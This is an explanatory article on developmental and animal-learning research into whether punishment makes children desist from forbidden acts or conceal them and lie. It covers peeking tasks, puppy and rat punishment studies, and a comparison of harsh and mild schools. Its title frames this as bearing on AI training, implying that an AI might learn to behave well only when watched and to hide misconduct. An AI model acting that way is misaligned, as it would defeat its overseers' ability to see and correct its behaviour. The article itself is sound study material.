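# Does punishment teach children to stop or to conceal? The developmental evidence and its bearing on AI training

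## How can stopping a forbidden act be told apart from hiding it?

Punishment, in the ordinary sense, is an unpleasant consequence that someone in authority imposes for breaking a rule. Parents scold, take toys away, keep children indoors and sometimes hit them, mostly in the hope that the child will not do the same thing again. But they can punish only the misbehavior they see or find out about, which makes the penalty detection-contingent. A girl whose father scolds her for taking biscuits can therefore avoid a second scolding either by leaving the biscuits alone or by waiting until he is out of the kitchen to take them.

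Developmental psychologists have worked on versions of this problem for most of a century. Maccoby (1992) gives the practical reason in *The Role of Parents in the Socialization of Children*, a history of the field. A society cannot assign a monitor to each of its members, and the monitors would need monitoring too, so children have to come to regulate themselves to some degree. Researchers have looked for that self-regulation under several names, including conscience, resistance to temptation and "out-of-sight compliance".

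### The terms

Desisting means no longer doing the forbidden act, even when nobody can see. A child who keeps off the biscuits only while her father is in the room has not desisted. Concealment means continuing the act while lowering the chance of getting caught, such as by waiting until the kitchen is empty, or denying it afterwards by saying "it wasn't me".

Learning theorists often count a consequence as punishment only if it makes the behavior less frequent. That definition is awkward here because it leaves open whose count of the behavior matters. A parent can see the behavior less often even though the child does it as often as before.

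Internalization means following a rule as one's own, without surveillance or expected punishment. Stanford University's *internalization process* says people keep to such rules "even without constant monitoring or enforcement". Internalization is one reason a child may stop a forbidden act, but boredom or a lasting fright can also make a child give it up.

Two styles of discipline recur throughout the research. Power assertion is discipline by force, threat or withdrawal of privileges. *Equifinality and multifinality in developmental paths to a hostile mindset* lists its milder forms as firm commands, warnings about consequences, taking a toy away, physically stopping the child and, on rare occasions, mild spanking, which it distinguishes from harsh or abusive control. Induction is discipline by explaining why an act is wrong, especially how it affects others. Parents who use it hope to arouse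 guilt based on empathy, according to *A Narrative Review about Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior in Childhood*. Before offering its own reformulation, *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Childs Internalization of Values* (Grusec and Goodnow, 1994) notes that psychologists have generally argued that the two styles differ in how far they lead to internalization. Testing that claim requires measuring what children do when they think they are unobserved.

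### Why watched conduct is ambiguous

While an adult is present, a child who has given up a forbidden act behaves the same way as one who is waiting for the adult to leave. Watching more closely does not help tell them apart, because being watched changes what the child does.

Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, measured how much being watched reduces stealing. They gave 5-year-olds a sheet with places for five star stickers and an envelope that held only four. A fifth star lay within reach on a second sheet, which the experimenter said was for another child who would play later. The experimenter then left some children alone and others with an unfamiliar child from the same day-care center, who watched from a meter and a half away. Children took the star in 24% of cases when alone and in 4% when watched,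 so an estimate based only on the watched group would have put the rate of theft at a sixth of its unwatched level.

The samples were small (24 children in each condition), but fear of an adult's penalty does not explain the gap well, because the observer was another child with no authority to punish, and the owner of the stickers was anonymous and absent. Children of this age seem to care how they look to others, and a threat of punishment would presumably give them another reason to behave well when someone is watching.

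Parents face the same ambiguity. *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation* (Kochanska and Aksan, 2006) distinguishes "committed" compliance, which is willing, from "situational" compliance, which lasts only under parental pressure. A parent who never leaves the room may have trouble telling which kind the child is showing.

### Leaving the child alone

An obvious way to tell stopping from hiding is to film the child when no adult is in the room. Herbert, Kim and Kochanska (2025), in *Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control*, did this with children aged four and a half. Early in a laboratory visit, each parent told the child not to touch the attractive objects on a low shelf. Near the end, the parent repeated the rule, asked the child to sort some blocks right in front of the shelf, and went into another room for eight minutes. Coders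 scored the recording in five-second segments, counting touches of under three seconds separately from longer ones. In a second test, the child spent three minutes alone with a guessing game that could be won only by breaking its rules.

The best-known procedure of this type is the temptation-resistance task, in which an experimenter forbids a child something, leaves the child alone with it and secretly observes. *Children's Conceptual Knowledge of Lying and Its Relation to Their Actual Behaviors* (Talwar, Lee and colleagues, 2002) describes a version that later researchers have followed closely. A child aged 3 to 7 sits with her back to a table and guesses toys from their sounds. The first two are easy. Before the third, an assistant calls the experimenter to the telephone. The experimenter explains that the next toy will be on the table with its sound playing, that a correct guess wins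 a prize, and that the child must not peek. The toy is a Barney doll, but the sound is a greeting-card tune unrelated to Barney, so listening doesn't help. The experimenter says "Remember, no peeking," then leaves and shuts the door loudly.

A hidden camera records the next minute. The experimenter, who does not know what the child did, rattles the doorknob before coming back in, covers the toy with a cloth and asks whether the child peeked. Coders later count a child as a peeker if she turned her head more than 90 degrees and looked straight at the toy. A peeker who answers "no" is classed as a liar, and one who answers "yes" as a confessor.

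In the first of the three experiments, 101 of 123 children peeked. All 101 had turned back to the permitted position by the time the experimenter walked in, either because they had finished or because they heard the door, so they appeared to have obeyed. Age made no significant difference to peeking, but 86% of the peekers aged 4 to 7 lied about it, compared with 37% of the 3-year-olds.

Psychologists still use the task. The kindergarten experiment in *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* follows almost the same script, including the mismatched sound and the cloth, and other psychologists have used the method in West African schools to compare pupils under harsh and mild discipline. But one minute with a plastic dinosaur is a small sample of a child's conduct. Kochanska and Aksan observed unsupervised children in three situations at two ages and found that the children's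 underlying tendency to keep rules accounted for less than half of the variation in any single measure, so a child who peeks once may still keep other rules.

### Asking afterwards, and coming back later

The question at the end of the task shows whether a child will admit to peeking, which the camera cannot. Without the camera, though, the answers would be nearly useless for telling who peeked, and not only because children lie. In *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds*, Białecka-Pikul, Białek and colleagues (2022) tried a gentler version of the task on 252 Polish toddlers. The researcher stayed in the room and turned her back for 30 seconds. Only 35% of the children peeked. Of the 90 who said they had peeked, 65 had not, most likely because children this young tend to say yes to adults.

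With older children the error is in the opposite direction. Talwar and colleagues also told their participants a story in which a child breaks a glass that the mother had said not to touch, and asked what they would tell the mother in that child's place. All of the 7-year-olds who answered said they would tell the truth, but 84% of the 7-year-olds who had peeked at the toy lied about it. Asking children what they would do, or whether lying is bad, evidently measures whether they understand the rule, but is a poor guide to whether they follow it.

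Children's answers also depend on the circumstances in which they are questioned. In the third of these experiments, 75% of peekers lied after discussing truth and lies with the experimenter, but only 59% lied after promising to tell the truth. Fear can make lying more likely. McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn't work* describes a later study of 372 children, led by Talwar, in which children who were afraid of punishment told the truth less often than children whom the experimenter had asked to be honest because it would please her or because it was right. In both studies, the peeking was already over when these conditions were introduced. If a threat led more children to deny peeking but didn't reduce the peeking itself, anyone relying on their answers would conclude that behavior had improved.

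Even a child alone in a laboratory may stay away from the toy because she suspects that the adult will find out somehow. A third kind of test therefore removes the threat. The experimenter returns weeks later, or sends someone else, puts the same object in front of the child and makes clear that the old threat no longer applies. If the child now plays with it, her earlier restraint depended on the threat. If she doesn't, she may have internalized the rule or simply lost interest in the toy, so the experimenter also needs a comparison group of children who never heard the threat. Some of the restraint such a test looks for does seem to last. Kochanska and Aksan found that children's unsupervised rule-keeping was moderately stable over a year, between the third and fourth years of life.

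### A worked example

A hypothetical example can show what a penalty can and cannot do. Suppose a forbidden act is worth 4 to a child. If she does it openly, an adult catches her with probability 0.8. Hiding it lowers that probability to 0.2, but the extra effort reduces the act's value to her by 1. Abstaining is worth 0. If the penalty is P, then on average acting openly is worth 4 − 0.8P and hiding is worth 3 − 0.2P.

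| Penalty | Act openly | Hide | Abstain | Best choice | How often an adult catches her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0 | Act openly | 80% |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Hide | 20% |
| 20 | −12 | −1 | 0 | Abstain | Never |

The child starts hiding the act instead of doing it openly once the penalty passes about 1.7, and abstains only when the penalty reaches 15. If a parent raises the penalty from 1 to 5, the number of times the parent catches the child falls from 80 to 20 in every hundred occasions. Misbehavior appears to have dropped by three quarters, but the child still does the forbidden thing every time.

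The upper limit rises if the child gets better at hiding with practice. If adults then catch her only one time in ten, the penalty needed to make her abstain doubles from 15 to 30.

If the adult leaves and nobody can see, the probability of getting caught is zero and the child has no need to hide. The act is then worth 4 again, whether the penalty is 1, 5 or 20. The child who abstained under the largest penalty has therefore not desisted in the sense defined above, because she goes back to the act as soon as she is sure she is alone.

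Internalization instead lowers the value of the act to the child, which is 4 in this example. Kochanska and Aksan describe guilt, whether felt or anticipated, as what drives conscience, and a child can't escape guilt by staying out of sight, as she can a parent's penalty. If guilt takes 5 off the value of the act, the act is worth −1 even when no one is watching. If the value only falls from 4 to 2, the child would still act when unobserved, but any penalty above 5, rather than above 15, would be enough to make her abstain when adults are around.

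### What the arithmetic leaves out

This is not an argument for very large penalties or a description of how children think. Children do not calculate probabilities, and the table omits at least four things that affect their behavior.

A child who has kept away from something for long enough may continue out of habit, so restraint that began with a threat could outlast it. Fear also works differently from weighing the expected punishment. Kochanska and Aksan draw on theory that most children feel anxious after a transgression and that this unpleasant feeling itself holds back the next one, more strongly in children with a fearful temperament. Such a child might stay away from the shelf in an empty room, even though, according to the table, she would go straight to it.

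Young children also have limited foresight and impulse control. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues had tested many of their toddlers at age 2 by putting a crisp under a transparent cup and asking them to wait up to 90 seconds for it. Those who later resisted peeking had waited 73 seconds on average, and those who later peeked had waited 47. Among the peekers, those who lied and those who confessed did not differ in self-control. The children who peeked seem more likely to have failed to hold back than to have decided the risk was worth taking, and the researchers doubt that the denials were deliberate lies.

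The table also leaves out the child's affection for the person imposing the penalty. Herbert and colleagues followed 102 families and found that power assertion at age four and a half was associated with poorer outcomes at 10 to 12, including weaker acceptance of adult values, only among children who saw the parent as less trustworthy and available. In a second sample of 200 families, where one outcome was how often the child touched the forbidden shelf when left alone, the same pattern appeared for mothers but not for fathers.

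## What does punishment teach about when an act is safe?

The girl in the worked example knew her chances of getting caught, but a real child has to learn them by noticing which acts led to a scolding, how soon it came and who was in the room. Much of what psychologists know about this kind of learning comes from experiments that gave rats electric shocks, because an experimenter can control exactly when a shock comes, then stop the shocks and see what the rat does.

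### After the shocks stop

The best-known of these experiments date from 1944, and Estes revised his explanation of them in *Outline of a Theory of Punishment* (1967). The rats first learned to press a bar for food, which they could earn once every four minutes. The control group and one experimental group trained for an hour, and a second experimental group trained for five. Estes then stopped the food for all the rats and, for the first 40 minutes, shocked those in the experimental groups each time they pressed the bar. Over the next four days he watched all the rats for an hour a day, with neither food nor shocks.

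Pressing no longer brought a reward, so every rat had reason to stop. Yet the punished rats pressed more once the shocks ended, when they should have kept pressing less and less if the shocks had simply sped up the decline. Those with an hour's training caught up with the control group, and those with five hours' training overtook it. The second result is hard to interpret because those rats had practiced five times as long as the controls. But even the first suggests that the shocks had suppressed the habit without erasing it.

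Estes suspected that the rats had learned to fear the place. In another experiment, he spent ten minutes shocking rats for pressing the bar, then removed it and put some of them back in the box for two hours while the others stayed out. When he put the bar back, the rats that had been in the box recovered much faster. Without the bar, they could have learned only that the box itself was safe.

*Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* (Shahan, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) recounts a rival explanation that Azrin and Holz suggested in 1966, in which the shocks worked as a signal. The shocks began when the food stopped, so a rat could have learned that shocks meant no food, and might have started pressing again because the absence of shocks suggested that food was back. On either account, the rats had kept the habit and were responding to a change in circumstances.

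But punished behavior doesn't always recover. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, reviewed experiments on rats, cats and dogs in which the shock ranged from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes. The weakest shocks only got the animal's attention. Stronger shocks stopped the behavior temporarily, and it later recovered fully. With still stronger shocks it recovered only in part, and with the strongest it did not recover at all. In *Punishment Inhibits an Instrumental Response in Hooded Rats* (1962), punished rats stayed off the bar for two weeks, and only one of four went back to it when the experimenters made them hungrier.

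Solomon was arguing against the view, associated with B. F. Skinner, that punishment suppresses behavior only temporarily. Skinner's evidence included an experiment in which the punishment was a slap on the paw. Epstein (1985), in *Positive Side Effects of Reinforcement*, adds that a single reward also has only a temporary effect. Azrin and Holz (1966), reviewing when punishment works best, emphasized making it intense from the start, delivering it immediately, and punishing every instance. These conditions help suppress an act while punishment is in force. Whether the animal holds back once the punisher has gone also depends on what it has learned to treat as a warning.

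### The punisher as a cue

Estes's revised theory can be written as a formula. Let *c* be the chance that a rat that has never been shocked would press the bar on a given trial, and let *a*, between 0 and 1, be how strongly a punished rat expects a shock. The chance that the punished rat presses is *c* × (1 − *a*). Once the shocks stop, each harmless press lowers *a*, and the chance of a press rises back toward *c*.

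The rat learns to expect a shock after whatever reliably precedes one. If a signal always comes before the shock, Estes argues, the rat's fear gradually narrows to the signal, because the rat learns that it is safe once the signal and the shock have ended. If shocks arrive without warning, the rat comes to fear many features of the box.

A parent can become a signal of this kind. Suppose the girl would take a biscuit 80% of the time when she sees the tin if she expected no scolding, and that her expectation of a scolding is 0.9 when her father is in the kitchen and 0.1 when he is out. The formula gives 8% with him there and 72% without him. The numbers are invented, but they show how this pattern could arise without her planning to hide anything, or even knowing why she feels freer when he leaves.

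Animals can learn when an act will be punished and when it is safe. When an experimenter alternates two signals and punishes an act only during one of them, the animal does it less during that signal and continues during the other. House-training relies on the same ability. Solomon points out that punishing a dog for urinating indoors works very well provided it can urinate outdoors unpunished. But the dog could instead learn that it is punished only when its owner is present, and keep urinating on the carpet when the owner is out.

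Fear may also carry over to new surroundings less well than appetite does. Solomon describes experiments in which shocks completely stopped rats from running down an alley to food, but the rats ran again in a similar alley. He thought the comparison was unfair because the rats had practiced a full run toward the food but no equally long run away from the shock. He predicted that more balanced training would remove most of the difference.

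Moffitt (1982), in *Relevance to Delinquency/Deterrence of the Learning Theory Model of Punishment*, supports the usual advice to parents to be consistent. She concludes that punishing every instance of an act works better than punishing some, and notes evidence that occasional punishment can even strengthen the act. But Estes's theory predicts that occasional shocks can also make a rat slower to resume pressing after the shocks end, because a rat already used to some presses without a shock takes longer to stop expecting one.

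How a child behaves when left alone depends partly on whether she can predict when misbehaviour will go unpunished. If a father misses, at random, one in five of the biscuits his daughter takes, she can never be sure she will get away with it. If he notices every biscuit she takes in front of him and none she takes while he is at work, she learns to take them while he is out, even though his discipline looks perfectly consistent to him.

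Restraint can also last only because the child or animal never tries the act again. A rat that stops pressing altogether never discovers that the shocks are over, and Estes expected pressing to recover slowly in such cases. Likewise, a child who never opens the tin again may still be afraid to open it, without having internalized the rule.

### Puppies alone with forbidden meat

The punisher is a good cue, but punishment might still produce restraint in an empty room if fear attaches to the act as well as to the person. Solomon quotes the learning theorist O. H. Mowrer's view that in punishment the animal's own behavior produces the frightening stimuli. A dog meets those stimuli whenever it starts the act, whether or not the punisher is there. The fear should then restrain the dog most if punishment comes at the very beginning of the act, before the dog has got what it wanted.

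Citing early observations, Solomon reported that puppies swatted with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded for eating pellets would starve to death if the meat was all they had. The experiment he published with Turner and Lessac in 1968 tested how much the timing of the swat mattered.

Each hungry puppy could choose between horsemeat, which puppies like very much, and dry laboratory food. An experimenter sitting nearby swatted some puppies with a rolled-up newspaper as soon as they touched the meat, others five seconds after they began eating it, and others after fifteen seconds. All three groups learned to leave the meat alone and eat the dry food while the experimenter was there.

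The experimenters then left the hungry puppies alone with the food in a series of daily tests. Puppies that had been swatted after a fifteen-second delay typically ate the meat within minutes. Those swatted after five seconds held out for about eight days, and those swatted immediately held out for about two weeks, which is still well short of the starvation Solomon had described earlier.

The puppies became distressed around the point in the sequence where they had been swatted. Those punished immediately were uneasy as they approached the meat, but showed little upset once they had given in and eaten it. Those punished after a delay went to the meat readily and became fearful during or after the meal. Fear could keep a puppy from the meat only if it came during the approach.

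A dog owner would probably call the second reaction guilt, although dogs may also look guilty because they expect a scolding, or because they see the chewed shoe that usually precedes one. The puppies' behavior suggests that distress after an act is poor evidence of the anticipated guilt that can stop a child from acting. So a child who cries over the empty tin may be no less likely to open the next one.

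### Stopping boys at the reach

Aronfreed and Reber (1965) ran a similar comparison with schoolboys. On each training trial, the experimenter set out an attractive toy and a dull one and asked the boy to choose. In one group, the experimenter said a sharp "No" as soon as a boy reached for the attractive toy, and explained that it was for older boys. Boys in a second group heard the same rebuke only after they had picked the toy up and held it for a moment. A control group had no such punishment. Boys in both punished groups soon learned to choose the dull toy. The experimenter then left each boy alone with another pair.

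Most of the boys rebuked late picked up the attractive toy, at a rate not much below the control group's. Only a minority of the boys stopped as they reached for a toy did so. The late rebuke came only seconds later, and the two groups had behaved much alike while the experimenter was watching.

Walters, Parke and Cane (1965) also punished young boys with a rebuke, either as they reached for attractive toys or after they had picked them up. Before being left alone with the toys, some boys watched a film of another child playing with forbidden toys, while others saw no film. The child in the film was rewarded by his mother, scolded by her, or left to play without consequence. When alone, boys who had been rebuked early touched the toys less than boys who had been rebuked late. Boys who saw the child scolded also touched them less than those who saw him rewarded or left to play without consequence,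 so a child can evidently learn something about the risk without being punished himself.

These experiments support the puppy result, but over a much shorter period. The boys were tested during the same visit as the training, with the same sort of toys, and the test lasted minutes. The late group also enjoyed holding the toy before the rebuke, so that small reward may explain part of the difference, along with the timing of the fear. When Parke gave children a reason for the rule in a 1969 experiment, the timing mattered much less.

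### From the laboratory to the kitchen

The timing results would be of limited use to parents if punishment had to come within seconds, since parents often discover misbehavior hours later. Language probably helps children connect a delayed punishment with what they did. Rats shocked 24 seconds after pressing a favorite bar were slower to abandon it than rats shocked at once, but a signal filling the gap removed the disadvantage. A parent can say which act the scolding is for, and a child can remember doing it. Moffitt makes a similar suggestion about adolescents in the juvenile courts. But language can also help a child learn when her father will be out, and so when she is unlikely to be caught.

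Moffitt also lists objections to applying laboratory results to real discipline. In a typical experiment, experimenters punish a hungry animal many times in a short period for one well-defined act. A parent may see a particular offense only occasionally, and usually wants the child to stop a whole class of behavior, such as taking things without asking. Moffitt looked for studies of whether punishing one act suppresses similar acts and found none, in animals or in people.

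Some defenders of the laboratory work reply that slaps, buzzers and confinement produce the same results as shocks. That may answer the complaint that shocks are peculiar, but not the other objections. Moffitt reports that Aronfreed himself warned in 1968 that children learn through social channels and ways of thinking that animal experiments leave out. He also thought that most experiments with children, which had them choose between a "correct" toy and a forbidden one, were poorly suited to showing whether punishment suppresses something a child strongly wants to do. Nobody knows how much the boys cared about the toys, whereas the puppies were hungry.

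The animal findings on intensity apply least well to children. Parents cannot acceptably use anything like the shocks that permanently stopped rats' punished behavior, and harsh treatment can also do damage. Solomon cites monkeys that refused food, developed tics and cried for long periods after a toy snake had frightened them during meals. Researchers have to test separately whether a severe threat restrains a child for longer than a mild one.

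Concealment also makes the conditions worse for the parent. If a girl waits until the kitchen is empty to take a biscuit, any scolding will come after she has eaten it, if it comes at all. Each time she goes unpunished, *a* in Estes's formula falls for an empty kitchen but stays high for a kitchen with her father in it.

Animal research also points to an approach that depends less on the parent's timing, which is to give the child another way to get what they want. Solomon observes that in most experiments where punishment had only a temporary effect, the animal had no such alternative and had to risk a shock or go hungry. When Whiting and Mowrer (1943) punished rats for taking one route to food and then opened another, the rats never went back to the old one. Solomon concludes that even very mild punishment can have lasting effects when there is another way to get the reward. Similarly,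 a child who can have a biscuit by asking after lunch has less reason to care whether anyone is in the kitchen.

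## Do harshly punished children lie more, and lie better?

Harsh discipline might make children lie more without making them misbehave less. When a girl has eaten a biscuit, any fear she had of a scolding has failed to stop her, but she can still try to avoid the scolding by saying that she hasn't eaten it. Solomon's puppies could do nothing more to avoid a swat once they had eaten the horsemeat.

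### Two schools in one neighborhood

Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee looked for this effect in a West African country that, according to HuffPost, had outlawed corporal punishment in public schools but still allowed it in private ones. They tested 84 children aged 3 and 4 from the same neighborhood who attended one of two private schools. The University of Toronto's announcement of the results, *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011), describes how the schools differed. At one, teachers publicly and routinely beat children with a stick, slapped their heads and pinched them for anything from disrupting a class to forgetting a pencil. At the other, teachers used time-outs and scoldings, and took children to the principal's office for more serious offenses.

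An experimenter who had grown up locally gave each child the temptation-resistance task alone. Most children at both schools peeked at the toy. When the experimenter asked about it, nearly all the peekers from the harsh school lied, compared with just over half of those from the mild school.

The peeking results give little support to the idea that punishment teaches children to stop. Most pupils whose teachers hit them for forgetting a pencil still turned around and looked at the toy. Their teachers had presumably never punished anyone for peeking at a toy, and the pupils may well have kept the rules that the teachers did enforce. But if the beatings had taught any general restraint, it was too weak to keep most of the children from looking. The schools may still have differed a little in how many children peeked, since 84 children are too few to show a small difference reliably.

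Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 children peek at each school, and that 95 lie about it at the harsh school and 55 at the mild one. An adult without a hidden camera would hear 5 confessions at the harsh school and 45 at the mild one, and might reasonably conclude that harsh punishment had almost ended peeking.

The experimenter also asked the children who had lied what the toy was. A child who hadn't looked couldn't know, so a liar has to name the wrong toy or claim not to know. Young children are bad at this. In a profile of Talwar, Trum describes a child who denies looking, guesses that the toy is a red dog, and then explains that she knows because she saw it. According to The Conversation's *Children learn to lie from the age of two* (2014), about 80% of liars aged 3 and 4 give themselves away when questioned this way, about 70% at age 5 and about 50% at ages 6 and 7. The liars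 at the harsh school kept up the lie better than those at the mild school. Talwar and Lee judged them as good at it as the 6- and 7-year-olds in earlier studies.

This comparison may understate the difference in skill. At the harsh school, nearly every child who peeked lied, while only about half did at the mild school. Those who lied at the mild school were probably the more capable half, because children lie more as their self-control and their understanding of other people's minds develop.

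In the experiment with the Barney doll, a little over a third of the 3-year-olds who peeked lied about it. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* reports that by age 5, about 90% of children who break the rule lie about it. Just over half of the peekers lied at the less punitive school, which is roughly what one would expect from a mixed group of 3- and 4-year-olds. Nearly all of them lied at the harsh school, as one would expect from 5-year-olds. The harsh school may therefore have led children to start lying earlier, since most come to do so anyway. If so, a count of liars at age 6 might show no difference between the schools, although the children from the harsh school might still lie more skillfully.

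### Other explanations for the gap

Lee concluded that corporal punishment improves children's lying skills. That is a strong claim to base on two schools, and the children were not randomly assigned to them. Parents who choose a school that uses the stick may also be more willing to use it at home.

Talwar and Lee got some evidence on this from a companion study with the psychologist Stephanie Carlson, at two schools that fit the same description. McGill University's *Spare the rod and develop the child* (2011) reports that the parents were largely civil servants, professionals and merchants, and that they endorsed physical punishment equally at both schools. This makes it less likely that the harsh school simply attracted harsher families, though parents who approve of hitting don't all do it equally often. If parents at the mild school also believed in physical punishment, some of their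 children were probably hit at home, and the study compared children who faced it both at school and at home with children who faced it only at home.

The study compared only two schools, so even if the families had matched perfectly, one principal who talked a lot about honesty, or one unusually gentle teacher, could have produced the same gap. Testing more pupils at the same schools would not have ruled that out. Other researchers can't easily go back and check, because Talwar and Lee agreed to keep the schools' locations confidential.

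The children also met the experimenter only once, and she was not one of their teachers. The pupils of the harsh school may have become habitual liars, or they may have expected any adult who asked about a broken rule to hit them. In the second case, children from the mild school would have lied just as readily if they had expected the same. Researchers could test this by convincing the children that nobody would hit them and seeing whether the difference in lying disappeared.

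Another doubt about the children's skill at lying is that some who seemed to feign ignorance may only have been cautious. Trum reports that teachers at the harsh school slapped pupils for wrong answers, so a child there had good reason to say "I don't know" whenever an adult asked her to guess, even if she had nothing to hide. Caution does not explain, though, why other children deliberately named the wrong toy.

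### When lying pays

Talwar's explanation is that a child who expects a beating has little to lose by lying, but needs to lie well. Let *P* be the harm to the child from the punishment for peeking, *L* the harm from any extra punishment for lying about it, and *q* the chance that the adult detects the lie. If the adult always punishes a confession, a child who confesses suffers *P*. A child who lies suffers *q* × (*P* + *L*) on average, which is less than *P* whenever *q* is below *P* / (*P* + *L*).

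At a school that beats children for forgetting a pencil, teachers can add little punishment for lying. If the punishment for the offense, *P*, is 10 and the extra punishment for lying, *L*, is 2, a child does better to lie unless the adult detects more than 83% of lies. At a school that scolds children for small offenses and sends them to the principal for serious ones, *P* might be 1 and *L* might be 3, and lying is the better choice only if the adult detects fewer than 25% of lies. If the adult catches the 80% of young liars who usually give themselves away, the child at the first school does better to lie and the child at the second does better to confess.

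The first child also has more to gain from practice. Lowering *q* from 0.8 to 0.5 saves her 3.6 units of punishment on average, but saves the other child only 1.2. A 3-year-old could learn this from experience, as the rats learned when pressing the bar was safe.

On this account, the problem at the harsh school was not only the severity of the beatings but also that trivial offenses were punished so heavily that a lie added little to the risk. If a school reserved its heaviest penalties for lying, children might lie less, at least those who lie badly, but skillful lying would become more valuable.

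### Planning and self-control

To lie well, a child has to hold back the name of the toy while she thinks of something else to say. This sort of self-control is part of what psychologists call executive function, which also includes planning and switching between rules. The companion study, *Effects of a punitive environment on children's executive functioning*, measured it in 63 children aged 3 to 6. The children had to wait for rewards and gifts, and to sort cards by one feature and then by another. Kindergartners at the two schools did about equally well, but first graders at the harsh school did significantly worse than those at the other school, even after the researchers controlled for verbal ability.

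This seems to fit badly with the finding about lying, because if good lying depends on executive function and harsh discipline holds executive function back, the children at the harsh school should have been worse liars. The two findings don't contradict each other outright, because the children in the lying study were 3 and 4, which is kindergarten age, and the companion study found no overall gap in executive function among kindergartners. But the harsh school's pupils didn't have better executive function either, so it can't explain why they lied more convincingly.

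Lee suggested that a harsh environment makes children more motivated to find any strategy that helps them survive in it, and lying is an obvious one. They may also get more practice at lying, and a child can become good at denying things to adults without getting better at planning in general. Older pupils could help to test this explanation, but the lying study included nobody over the age of four. First-graders at the harsh school should have lost their advantage if skill at lying depends mainly on executive function, and kept it if the skill depends on motive and practice.

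The first-grade gap is uncertain because the researchers compared younger children with older ones instead of following the same children as they grew. The gap could reflect one weak first-grade teacher, or parents who moved their abler children elsewhere. The groups were also small, with about 16 children in each if the 63 were spread evenly over two schools and two grades.

Larger studies have found similar results. *Spanking predicts lower cognitive skills in children, study finds* (Dolan, 2023) describes an analysis of more than 12,000 children in which spanking was associated with weaker inhibitory control and less flexible thinking. Parenting Science describes an analysis that statistically matched spanked and unspanked 5-year-olds on their earlier executive function, behavior problems and home life. The spanked children still scored lower a year later, but the difference was small.

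### Threats and appeals before the question

An experiment avoids the problem of parents choosing the school, because the experimenter decides what each child hears. Talwar, Cindy Arruda and Sarah Yachison ran one for *The effects of punishment and appeals for honesty on children's truth-telling behavior* (2014), the study of 372 children mentioned earlier. The children were 4 to 8 years old, and 251 of them peeked. Before asking whether they had peeked, the experimenter told some children that they would be in trouble if they had. In both the threatened and unthreatened groups, some children heard that the experimenter would be happy if they told the truth (an external appeal), some heard that telling the truth was right and would make them happy with themselves (an internal appeal), and the rest heard no appeal.

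The Conversation gives approximate rates of lying for each combination:

| What the child heard about honesty | No punishment expected | Punishment expected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Over 80% lied | Over 80% lied |
| The experimenter would be happy | About 50% lied | About 50% lied |
| Telling the truth is right | About 40% lied | About 80% lied |

In the first row, where there was no appeal, children lied about as often whether or not they had heard the threat. This doesn't fit well with the view that threats cause lying. Children who have just broken an adult's rule may expect trouble whatever she says, so they learn nothing new from a threat. Most children also lied without the threat, which left little room for an increase.

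The threat made a large difference only in the last row. Appealing to children's own standards cut lying by about half among those who expected no punishment, but had almost no effect on those who did. Talwar concluded that the threat of punishment can make children less likely to tell the truth when someone encourages them to. The table supports that conclusion, but not the broader claim that any threat makes any child lie more.

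It is less clear why the external appeal still worked under threat. A child who hears "I will be happy if you tell the truth" may expect the adult to welcome a confession, and so may fear the threat less. A child who hears that honesty is right still expects as much trouble as before. Age may matter too. McGill University reports that the younger children told the truth mainly to please the adult, while the older ones relied more on their own standards. The older children were slightly less likely to peek, but those who did were more likely to lie and better at maintaining the lie.

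Lee and other colleagues had also tested the effect of reading children a story before asking them about the toy. Inside Science reports that peekers were three times more likely to confess after hearing about George Washington owning up to cutting down the cherry tree than after tales in which a liar gets eaten or grows a long nose. Lee had expected the story in which the liar gets eaten to work best. In a second experiment, the researchers rewrote the Washington story so that he lied and his father took away his axe. *Chopping the Cherry Tree*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that children who heard this version were no more honest than the others. The rewritten story left out both the confession and the father's praise for it, so either could have made the difference. The evidence on moral stories in general is limited and disputed.

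### The broken toy

A child who lies about peeking is hiding something she chose to do. In child abuse investigations, interviewers more often meet children who are keeping quiet about something an adult did, perhaps because the adult told them to. Thomas Lyon, Jodi Quas and their colleagues designed experiments with this problem in mind, and many of the children they tested had been removed from home because of serious abuse or neglect.

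*The Effects of Promising to Tell the Truth* (Quas, Stolzenberg and Lyon, 2018) describes the usual set-up. An interviewer leaves a child aged 4 to 9 alone in a room, and a friendly stranger comes in and suggests playing with the toys on the shelves. For about half the children, two of the toys seem to break in their hands. The stranger says this is not good, puts the toys back so nobody will know, and asks the child to keep quiet because they might get into trouble. The interviewer then returns, chats with the child for five minutes, and asks the child to tell her everything that happened.

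With no special instruction, 31% of the children told her about the breakage. Among those who first promised to tell the truth, 61% did, though the promise worked mainly with the older children. So did 63% of those who heard that the stranger had already told the interviewer "everything that happened" and wanted them to tell the truth. No child whose toys had stayed intact invented a breakage at this stage. The researchers suspect that hearing about the stranger's supposed confession made children less afraid of how both adults would react. A child who thinks the interviewer already knows also has less to gain from silence, because *q*, in the terms used above, is close to 1.

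The interviewer offered reassurance only later, to children who had still not mentioned the broken toys. She first asked whether anything bad had happened to the toys. If the child said no, she said the child wouldn't get in trouble with her and that they could fix it, then asked again. Of the 48 children who had kept the secret until then, 22 now admitted the breakage. But the direct question and the reassurance came so close together that it is hard to know how much the reassurance added.

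Lyon and Dorado had tested reassurance separately in *Truth induction in young maltreated children* (2008). A confederate encouraged maltreated children aged 5 to 7 to play with an attractive toy, then told them they might get in trouble for it. Among children who understood truth and lies well enough to take an oath in court, both reassurance that they wouldn't get in trouble for telling and a promise to tell the truth made them more likely to admit playing. In a second experiment, nobody played with the attractive toy. Reassurance led some children who could not have qualified for the oath to say falsely that they had played with it, but the promise did not. If an interviewer names the misdeed while promising no trouble, a confused child may take it as a hint.

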